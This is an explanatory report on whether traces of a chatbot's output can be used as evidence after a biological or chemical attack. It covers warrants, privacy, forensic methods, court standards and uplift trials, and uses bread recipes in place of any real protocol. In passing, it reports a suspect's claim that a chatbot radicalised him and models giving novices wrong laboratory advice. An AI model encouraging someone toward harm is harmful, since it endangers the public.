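After an attack by an unknown person, police may have a document but not know which account to name in a warrant. A court has approved at least one warrant that started from the text of a conversation. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes an undercover agent's chat with the unidentified administrator of child abuse websites, who shared some of his ChatGPT prompts and answers. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The government obtained a warrant for the account behind the exchanges,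 and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely, because the warrant covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy answers. In the terms used above, m was close to zero. But according to Infor.pl's *Masz AI w telefonie?*, a Polish report, investigators identified the suspect from what he had told the agent about his life and in the end didn't need OpenAI's data, so the case doesn't show that a match can identify an unknown attacker.

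A search for everyone who received a similar protocol would be a very different request. Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, because investigators start with the data and use it to look for a suspect. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court considered a warrant that made Google identify phones near a robbed credit union. It ruled that obtaining the location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the decision may affect warrants for people who typed particular search terms. How the ruling applies to chatbot prompts remains open.

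### The privacy objection

The main objection to reverse warrants is that they expose people nobody has reason to suspect. Pfefferkorn gives the example of police asking who searched for a certain address. The answer might include an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. With the frozen salt, it would include 108,000 bakers. The conversations are also unusually private, since many people use chatbots as they would a doctor or therapist. Levenson (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the lack of legal protection for these conversations a "huge issue".

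Courts could allow only narrow searches. Pfefferkorn herself accepts that the 2025 warrant was properly limited, though she expects police to ask for broader ones. A court could require a long passage of text to search for, and an estimate of how many matches would occur by chance, before approving a search. This would protect most users but rule out searches based on a page of notes, where investigators have the fewest alternatives.

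Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers accept queries only from trusted people, limit the number of queries, and answer only yes or no. A yes would be useful evidence that the provider's model wrote the text, but it would not show the account, the prompts or the time.

As a compromise, the provider could search in stages, first reporting only how many conversations match and how closely. A judge would then decide whether police may learn any names. Google's procedure in *Chatrie* also narrowed the data in stages, but Justice Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that the search was unconstitutional, partly because no judge supervised the later steps. A judge would therefore need to approve each stage.

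A provider can't search conversations it has deleted, so how long it should keep them is also disputed. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text is a good enough reason to override deletion requests temporarily under European privacy law, and that stored answers could help a company prove its innocence. OpenAI opposed indefinite retention in the New York Times case, saying that the practice would mean abandoning long-standing privacy norms. The argument for an override is much stronger for one account under investigation than for everybody's conversations, because nearly all of those will never be evidence.

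Providers could also end the dispute by changing how they store data. Pfefferkorn notes that reverse warrants for location data grew to more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. Google then moved the data onto users' devices and could no longer search it.

### When the model ran on the attacker's own computer

An open-weight model on a private computer leaves no provider's copy to search, and no company can confirm the time or the user. Any remaining evidence is likely to be on the attacker's devices:

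- the model's files, which identify the exact version, including any further training
- conversations saved by the chat program, along with its settings and logs
- a browser's record of the download, or the history of typed commands
- fragments of deleted files or of the computer's memory that the system wrote to disk.

Saved conversations are the most useful of these, because they can contain the full prompts and answers. They are weaker evidence than a provider's records, since the owner could have edited them or changed the computer's clock. A model file alone shows only that the suspect could have asked for the method, and many people download models for ordinary reasons.

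Investigators who have the model can run it themselves. If they also recover the prompt, the settings and the seed (the number that starts the random draws), the same software may reproduce the answer word for word, although different hardware can change it. An exact reproduction of a long answer would be nearly as convincing as a stored copy. Without the seed, they can still calculate how probable the seized document's wording is under that model and compare that with its probability under other models, as in the tests of writing style.

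Devices can also preserve conversations with hosted chatbots after the provider has deleted them. When the FBI arrested a man named Heppner in November 2025, agents seized devices containing documents from his use of an AI tool. His lawyers claimed 31 of these documents were privileged, but Judge Rakoff rejected the claim in February 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers*.

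## Would such evidence stand up after a biological or chemical attack?

Traces of a model's output could give investigators a useful lead after a biological or chemical attack, but most would be hard to defend in court. A stored conversation is the main exception. The other traces depend on wording or on many separate choices, and investigators who have only what the attacker left at the scene may find neither. None of the studies described so far measured error rates on the kind of notes an attacker would write.

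### What investigators recover

Investigators collect samples from the scene and the victims, search homes and workplaces for equipment and notebooks, copy data from phones and computers, and trace purchases. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI carried out 80 searches, reviewed 26,000 emails and conducted more than 10,000 witness interviews, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

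Some of the evidence has to exist before the attack. Bryan argues in *Biological Attribution* that finding a culprit requires samples from before the outbreak, documents showing who handled each one, and records of unusual purchases. But health officials usually start collecting samples only once they know disease is present.

If no notebook or device survives, specialists have to infer the method partly from physical remains. They work out which methods could have left those remains, then use equipment and receipts to narrow the possibilities. In the bread example, the loaf has five cuts, its crust suggests a range of oven temperatures, and a receipt limits how much flour the baker could have used, but many recipes would still fit.

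A reconstructed method is written in the analyst's words, not the attacker's, so a watermark or style test could only reveal something about the analyst, or about a chatbot the analyst used to draft the report.

That leaves the choices, and few of them are visible. In the made-up figures used earlier, the frozen salt, eleven folds and five cuts together had a likelihood ratio of 180 in favour of the chatbot. Only the cuts can be seen in the loaf, and their ratio is 5. If the odds were 20 to 1 against the chatbot beforehand, they are still 4 to 1 against it afterwards. Vague values are even weaker evidence. If a laboratory can say only that the oven was between 200 and 240°C, and 98 percent of the chatbot's recipes and 90 percent of people's recipes are in that range, the ratio is 1.1.

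Reconstruction can also become circular. An analyst who fills a gap by checking what the chatbot recommends will produce a method that matches the chatbot's answer, so the analyst should finish and date the reconstruction before seeing any model's output.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax investigation shows that a scientific match can be consistent with the suspected source without ruling out others. The bacteria in the letters included several genetic variants. Scientists developed tests for some of them, and the FBI compared the letters with samples from laboratories around the world. The results pointed to RMR-1029, a flask at a US Army research institute. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the institute, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, before any trial.

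A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and concluded that the link to the flask was "not as conclusive" as the Justice Department had stated.

| Question | What the committee found | Similar problem with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the FBI identify the strain? | Yes, correctly | A test may show that some model wrote a text but not which one |
| Did the bacteria come from the flask? | The genetic results were consistent with this but didn't prove it or rule out other sources | Notes that fit one chatbot's answer may also fit another's |
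| Could the same mutations have arisen separately? | Possibly, and investigators hadn't explored this rigorously | Two models, or a model and a person, may make the same error |
| Was the flask the immediate source? | No, there was at least one step in between | The attacker may have copied a friend's notes of the chatbot's answer |
| How much time and skill did the attacker need? | Anything from days to months, with no significant conclusion about skill | A method doesn't show how much help its user had |

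Shared mutations work like the indicative errors in manuscripts, and even an unlikely one can arise twice, as "vegetative electron microscopy" apparently did.

The FBI's reference collection also had flaws. Its instructions weren't precise enough to ensure that every laboratory prepared its samples the same way. One disputed sample came from the suspect himself. The Justice Department argued that it hadn't come from the flask, but the committee considered the genetic evidence for this weaker than the department had claimed. If victims sued an AI company, sample answers supplied by that company would raise a similar conflict of interest.

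The committee accepted that the science had produced leads. A match with a chatbot could be useful in the same way, by telling police which provider to ask for records. It becomes a problem if officials present that lead as proof. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the committee wanted the limits of forensic science explained clearly to the public. The committee also struggled to establish what the FBI had concluded, because the FBI hadn't put its scientific conclusions in writing and officials' accounts differed.

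David Relman, the committee's vice chair, said that newer DNA sequencing "could have strengthened or weakened" the link to the flask. Tests for AI text will probably improve too, so investigators should keep the original pages and files, as well as exact copies of any open-weight models they suspect were used.

### Why success in a closed contest doesn't carry over

The winning system in the 2021 genetic engineering contest described in the first section was right in 81.9 percent of cases, but such systems can name only laboratories whose work is in their training data. If there were a 30 percent chance that the laboratory behind a real incident was in that data, even a system that performed as well as the contest winner would have only about a 25 percent chance of naming the right laboratory as its top answer (0.30 × 0.819).

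The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens are missing from the public collections, and that data from secret laboratories may be impossible to get. Most of the research has used plasmids, small DNA molecules common in laboratory work, so the systems may do worse on pathogens. Real samples may also be degraded or incomplete, and some engineering techniques leave no detectable signature.

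Text classifiers have the same closed-set problem. An attacker can also easily reword a protocol, a problem that DNA tracing doesn't face, although DNA may degrade or mutate after it leaves a laboratory. Even correctly identifying the chatbot narrows the search much less than identifying a laboratory, because a laboratory may have a few dozen staff while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

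A less specific attribution is sometimes more reliable. In a 2020 study, researchers at MIT identified which of 33 countries engineered plasmids came from with over 75 percent accuracy. This might help trace a secret laboratory if it shares methods with others nearby. Similarly, a text examiner can name a family of models when the evidence doesn't support naming a version.

The Bulletin also warns that an opaque system can be confidently wrong, for instance by linking a sample to one laboratory because of a DNA sequence that is common contamination. PlasmidHawk, a system from Rice University, shows which DNA fragments led to its prediction, so a person can check whether they are distinctive. A text examiner should likewise be able to check which words and steps produced a match, because they may have come from a widely read source.

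### How experts weigh laboratory evidence

Experts don't rely on laboratory evidence alone. Warmbrod (2025), in *Advancing Thinking on Evidence for Biological Event Investigations*, interviewed specialists in science, public health, arms control and policy, then gave participants two fictional cases. In one, they decided whether a man was the victim of a biological weapon and, separately, who threw the dart that hit him. They ranked each piece of evidence by its influence on their answers and stated how confident they were.

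Participants often considered genetic and laboratory data very strong evidence, but other evidence, such as intelligence reports or the pattern of illness, was critical when they judged credibility, intent and whether anyone could act on the findings. Similarly, a watermark might persuade experts that a model wrote a protocol, but it wouldn't show what the user intended, though the user's messages might. Fictional cases show what persuades experts, but not which evidence would lead them to the right culprit in a real case.

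Investigators have frameworks for cybercrime, nuclear activity and chemical forensics, but Warmbrod found none specific to deliberate or accidental biological events. Warmbrod's proposed framework covers technical capabilities, investigative strategy, and the social and political context. Politics can stop an inquiry. For example, Bryan says investigators of animal disease sometimes trace an outbreak to particular farms and then go no further, because naming a culprit could lead to export bans, lawsuits or retaliation.

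Bryan recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but they can all leave the same question open. When African swine fever, a disease of pigs, appeared in 2024 about 250 miles from the nearest known infection, fewer than 0.1 percent of simulations of natural spread produced such a jump. Bryan concluded that people had carried the disease, deliberately or by accident. If the simulation is realistic, this result is strong evidence against natural spread, but it doesn't distinguish a saboteur from a careless traveller. Similarly, evidence that a person is unlikely to have written a protocol unaided doesn't identify the chatbot.

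### What an American court would ask

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it and generally accept it, what its error rate is, and what standards control its use. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists the four requirements in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence: the opinion must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The side offering the opinion must show that it more likely than not meets all four.

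Each trace would face a different objection:

- **Watermark:** A test with a valid p-value has a known false positive rate, but the defence can't check the result independently if the company keeps its key secret.
- **Writing style:** The best detectors have very low error rates on long prose, so the dispute would be about applying them to a page of notes.
- **Shared errors:** The weak point is the data, because the ratio depends on how often people make the same error without a model.
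- **Stored conversation:** The expert has little to infer. The defence would probably dispute who was typing or whether the log is genuine.

Judges can also exclude experts who don't understand their own tools. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that experts who rely blindly on an AI system's analysis can be excluded for this reason. An examiner would take that risk by asking a general-purpose model which chatbot wrote the notes and passing on its answer.

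A jury might also hear an AI system's finding from someone who isn't an expert, such as a company technician who ran the detector but doesn't know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) noted that Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover this. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to AI output, and the latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced that output.

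Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent organisations have evaluated it, and whether the other side has access to it. A detector that only its developer had tested, and only on essays, would do badly on all three. A system that nobody can explain could still qualify if validation studies showed a low error rate.

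Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. After months of public comment, the committee revised it in May 2026 but decided not to move it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Experts invited to an October meeting struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software output, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Lawyers could argue over the same distinction with watermark detectors, since one uses a trained model and another only counts tokens. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

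The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on fabricated evidence. Under that rule, a defendant who claimed that an incriminating chat log was an AI fake would need some evidence of fabrication. The prosecution would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic.

### What the jury would have to decide

Evidence that a judge admits may still fail to convince the jury. In a murder trial, prosecutors would have to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, but they usually wouldn't have to prove that the method came from a chatbot, because the charge is the same wherever the defendant learned it. The chatbot's role might matter only as evidence of planning.

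The source matters much more in a civil lawsuit against an AI company, where the plaintiff generally has to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). In the first section's example, the 80 percent probability that the chatbot was the source would meet that standard on this point, but the 27 percent probability after the baking blog became another possible source would not. The company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to look for a published source.

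### How judges have treated AI-text detectors

Most rulings on AI-text detectors so far concern students. Adelphi University in New York punished Orion Newby after Turnitin's detector rated his paper 100 percent AI-generated. Tan and Cheong report in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* that two other detectors rated Newby's paper entirely human. In January 2026, a state judge reversed the punishment and ordered the university to clear his record.

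CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* said the court had found that Newby did not use AI to cheat. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, describes a narrower ruling that the plagiarism finding was without merit because Adelphi had failed to consider his evidence.

Other decisions seem to have depended on whether the process was fair. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) counted one clear win for a student, two for schools and three pending cases by June, and found no ruling that a detector was itself unlawful. Its *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* argues that the schools won because teachers had used their own judgement as well as a detector's score. GradPilot isn't a legal authority, so this tally is only a rough guide.

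Human judgement can also be unfair. Dorsey (2026), in *U. Mich. Student's AI Bias Claims Survive In Part*, reports that a federal judge allowed a student to pursue disability discrimination claims against the University of Michigan. The student says the university wrongly accused her of using AI because her writing had traits associated with her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders. The judge has not decided whether she is right.

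These rulings suggest that an examiner who reports one positive result and ignores two negative ones will have trouble defending that result. They don't settle whether a detector would satisfy Rule 702 in a criminal trial.

Chat records have been much more damaging in court. In a lawsuit over a fatal explosion at a Houston factory, an engineer testifying for 3M had used ChatGPT to prepare his report. The other side's lawyers found five pages of ChatGPT output among 14,000 pages of documents, and he then handed over about 350 pages of chat history. It included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault", according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The jury assigned 3M 30 percent of the fault in a $61.5 million verdict, but it is not known how much the chats contributed.

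Forensic examiners may have to disclose their own AI chats too. In a separate case against Shell, a federal magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to produce its expert's AI prompts, ruling that they were part of the expert's method. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

### What an intelligence agency can say

Intelligence agencies can report a conclusion that would be too uncertain for a criminal conviction. American analysts state how likely they think something is and, separately, how much confidence they have in that judgement. "Likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. Confidence can be high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the sources and the reasoning. In January 2025, for example, the CIA judged that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature, but with low confidence.

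The frozen salt shows why the distinction is useful. Before a search for published sources, an analyst might say that the recipe likely came from the chatbot, but with low confidence, because one blog could reverse the conclusion. If a thorough search finds no such blog, the probability may barely change, but the analyst can be more confident in it.

A government could reasonably act on a low-confidence judgement by asking providers to search their records or by warning other countries. Sanctions or criminal charges would need much higher confidence. Outsiders often can't check the reasoning behind such judgements, because it may depend on secret sources. Even the anthrax committee didn't see the classified material on the case, so it couldn't comment on how it had influenced the FBI.

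A court applying *Daubert* would also want a measured error rate, which is different from a stated level of confidence like the one Google's analysts gave in the software exploit case.

### The tests that are missing

Researchers could measure error rates with harmless tasks:

1. Ask several hundred volunteers to bake bread and keep notes. Some use a chatbot, some use a cookbook or blog, some use both, and some work unaided.
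2. Collect different kinds of evidence, including pasted files, handwritten notes, translations, and reconstructions from the loaf alone.
3. Include sources that the examiners have no samples from, such as a newly released model.
4. Give the material to examiners who don't know where it came from or how many volunteers used a chatbot.
5. Publish the results for each kind of evidence separately.

This would require many volunteers, because examiners would need about 3,000 tests without a false accusation to show that the rate of false accusations is below 0.1 percent. Bread also isn't a perfect substitute for a demanding technical protocol, so researchers should repeat the study with other harmless procedures, such as cleaning and adjusting a microscope.

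Error rates also depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. If examiners get 38 cases right and 2 wrong and call 60 inconclusive, their error rate is 2 percent of all cases but 5 percent of the cases they decided. A court would need both figures and the number of inconclusive answers.

In real cases, examiners should know as little as possible about the suspect. They need to know what language the notes are in and what kind of document they are, but not whether the suspect paid for Claude or has confessed. That information could influence how they interpret an ambiguous phrase, and the court might then count it twice, once directly and once through the examiner's opinion.

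Suppose a Claude subscription has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the notes have a ratio of 5. Their combined ratio is 20, which turns odds of 20 to 1 against Claude into even odds. If the examiner knows about the subscription and includes it in the ratio for the notes, reporting 20 instead of 5, the court may multiply by 4 again and get 80. The odds would then seem to be 4 to 1 in favour of Claude.

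Laboratories should do this work before an attack. The anthrax committee found that developing and validating the genetic tests took a long time and slowed the investigation, and that scientists could still have done more to measure how well the tests performed. A laboratory that began testing text methods only after an attack would face the same delay, and the provider might withdraw the suspected model before the tests were ready.

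## Does a match show that the AI's output made a difference?

A match can show that an attacker had a model's output, and sometimes that the attacker followed it. It rarely shows that the output made a difference, because that requires separate evidence of what the attacker would have managed without it.

| Finding | Evidence that supports it | What could mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker had the output | A saved copy, or a conversation in the attacker's account | Somebody else used the device or account |
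| The attacker followed it | A step that appears in the attacker's actions only after the model suggested it | The attacker read about the same step elsewhere that week |
| The attacker couldn't have done as well without it | Failed attempts that the model's advice put right, little relevant skill, no other usable source | Practice or a friend's help would have solved the problem anyway |

### Before and after the answer

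The order of events is usually the best evidence that somebody followed an answer. Suppose a baker's draft of 1 March has three cuts and no mention of the freezer. On 3 March, he gets a chatbot answer that recommends freezing the salt and making five cuts. He buys a small freezer tub on 4 March, and a photo from 5 March shows the salt in the freezer beside a loaf with five cuts. The tub alone would be weak evidence, since people freeze all sorts of things. It is much harder to find another explanation for a step that is missing from the draft, present in the answer and then visible in what he did.

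How much the timing adds depends on when he might have changed the recipe anyway. Suppose 60 percent of people who take a step from a chatbot try it within two days. If the baker had learned the step elsewhere, at a random point in 60 days of preparation, he would have had a 2 in 60 chance of starting in those same two days. The timing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.033, or 18. But people tend to do their research in bursts. If he also read several baking blogs on the evening of 3 March, the chance of a change in those two days without the chatbot might be 50 percent, and the ratio would be only 1.2. Investigators therefore need his browsing history for that week as well as the chat. (All these figures are made up.)

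Early drafts can also mislead, because experienced people don't write down what they do by habit. Some reliance on the chatbot also doesn't show in the final recipe. If the first draft includes covering the dough with a damp cloth and the baker cuts that step on the chatbot's advice, a reader of the final version has no reason to notice the omission.

Purchases are weaker evidence than a record of what somebody did. In a 2025 laboratory trial, 60 of the novices with access to AI models requested materials for a DNA assembly task. Judging by the requests alone, 56 of them appeared to have asked for the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several components, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination.

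### Following bad advice

If an attacker carried out a step that the model invented, such as freezing the salt, that shows reliance on the model even if the step hindered the attack. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests that following a model can harm a project. The models often recommended wrong components for the DNA assembly task, and Rodriguez and colleagues think these mistakes may partly explain why access to AI helped so little overall. An investigator who matched a participant's wrong components to a model's answer would have strong evidence of reliance, even though the model had probably made things worse. A strong match therefore doesn't show how much the model affected the outcome, or even whether it helped.

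### What controlled trials have found

To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have a model with similar people who don't. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers asks whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks "they could not otherwise perform".

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this question. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with the models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference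 that could easily be due to chance.

So few people completed the core sequence that, if the models had doubled the odds of completing it, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

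Earlier evidence came from exercises on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND in which 45 participants planned a hypothetical biological attack. Groups with a model and the internet did not score significantly higher than groups with the internet alone. Peppin and colleagues add that information is only an early part of such an attack, which also takes equipment, materials and laboratory skill. The RAND study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old.

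Newer models have helped much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems, with or without mid-2025 models.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |
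| Hong and colleagues | Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy across all computer-based tasks | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average score on a task with the key paper supplied | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The last row is directly relevant to attackers who had other good sources. It was the only one of eight sets of tasks on which the models gave no advantage, and the one for which both groups received the published paper they most needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models gave no advantage because participants no longer had to find the information. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and the models sometimes refused to help. But the explanation is plausible, and it is the main reason a trace of use is weak evidence of uplift when the attacker could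 easily have found the same help elsewhere.

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues report that these models cope better with badly written prompts and no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Until somebody runs one, the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what an attacker could have gained from a current model.

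### One attacker is not an average

Even a precise average wouldn't show whether one particular attacker needed the model. Suppose 30 of 100 bakers make a good loaf using only the internet, and 42 of another 100 do so with a chatbot as well. The ratio of the success rates is 1.4, about the same as the estimate from the laboratory trial.

If the chatbot never ruins anyone's bread, 30 of the 42 successful bakers would have succeeded without it, and the other 12 (29 percent) needed it. If its bad advice ruins the loaf for 10 bakers who would have succeeded without it, only 20 of the 42 would have succeeded anyway, and the other 22 (52 percent) needed it. In the most extreme case, the chatbot ruins the loaf for all 30 bakers who would have succeeded without it, and all 42 successes depended on it. A trial can't distinguish between these cases, because the totals are the same in each and no baker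 can make the same first attempt both with and without the chatbot.

An attacker may also differ from the people in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Most participants were undergraduates. They had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire anything, and the models they used ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked an attacker's questions. Investigators therefore can't learn much from the results about a trained virologist or someone working in a garage.

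A ratio measured in a trial doesn't carry over directly to attacks either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecast is a judgement, not a measurement, but it shows that they thought much of the risk depended on other things.

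Investigators can get better evidence about whether a particular attacker needed the model by recruiting volunteers with a similar background. They could give the volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty and the books and websites the attacker had, but no model. If 80 percent succeed, the attacker probably didn't need the model. If none succeed, the case that the model helped is much stronger, though the attacker may still have had skills or help from someone else that the volunteers lacked.

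### One error, two questions

The frozen salt shows how differently the same evidence can bear on use and uplift. Suppose investigators start with odds of 4 to 1 against the baker having used the chatbot, then find the frozen salt in his recipe. If we ignore the possibility that a blog includes the same step, this finding has a likelihood ratio of 80, so the odds become 20 to 1 in favour, a probability of 95 percent.

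They also know that he has baked for years and owns a good cookbook. They therefore think that, if he did use the chatbot, there is only a 10 percent chance that he would have done worse without it. The chatbot puts the salt in the freezer in 40 percent of its answers, whether or not the reader needs its help. If bakers of both kinds are equally likely to copy the step, the likelihood ratio for needing the chatbot, given that he used it, is

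0.40 / 0.40 = 1

and the 10 percent stays where it was. The probability that he both used the chatbot and needed it rises from 2 to 9.5 percent, but only because use has become more likely.

In practice, the error may be weak evidence that the baker needed the AI's help, because an experienced baker is more likely to recognise a pointless step and leave it out. If bakers who could have managed alone copy the step half as often as those who couldn't, the ratio is 2, and the 10 percent rises to 18 percent. But his years of baking and his cookbook are far better evidence of whether he needed help than anything he copied.

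### Help that leaves little trace

All this could make investigators too sceptical that the AI's output made a difference. Even if someone could have finished without a model, it may have helped them finish sooner or recover from more mistakes, or made them more willing to carry on. A final protocol records almost none of this.

Speed is the easiest of these to measure. In the laboratory trial, people with the models completed the cell culture task about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts, although Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed on the other tasks. If an attacker finishes six days sooner, investigators have six fewer days to catch them. But the written method could be the same with or without a model, so only dated drafts, receipts or messages would show the time saved.

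Help with troubleshooting can also leave no trace. Suppose the baker's dough won't rise, and the chatbot works out from his description that the water was too hot. Next time he uses cooler water, as in his cookbook's recipe. His final recipe matches the cookbook and shows no sign of the chatbot's help, although the chatbot may have rescued the project. Zhang and colleagues found signs that this kind of help is important. The share of responses containing corrections of major errors was 37 percentage points higher among novices with models, though the estimate is very uncertain and came from an automated reading of their answers.

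People may not realise which kind of help made the difference. Only 12 percent of the participants with access to models rated error detection the most useful kind of help, while many more chose explanations or finding information. A suspect may therefore be honestly mistaken about how a chatbot helped.

Encouragement is harder still to assess. People with the models were more likely to start the laboratory tasks and got further through them, and those in the computer-based study gave more confident answers. But the researchers assigned the tasks in both studies, so neither can show whether a model makes anyone more willing to do harm. If a suspect says that a chatbot radicalised him, as the French teenager did, investigators could not confirm or refute this from a list of materials and timings.

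If investigators count such help, they may assume it whenever they find a long conversation. In the laboratory trial, participants' use of the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens. Heavier use did not significantly predict success at cell culture, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Thousands of messages are evidence of effort, but the user may have spent much of that effort following wrong answers.

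To tell whether the AI's output helped the attacker or wasted their effort, investigators have to trace individual problems through the record: what went wrong, what the attacker asked, what the model answered, what the attacker changed, and whether the next attempt worked. This requires evidence of failed attempts, so police should keep the failed products they seize as well as any that worked.
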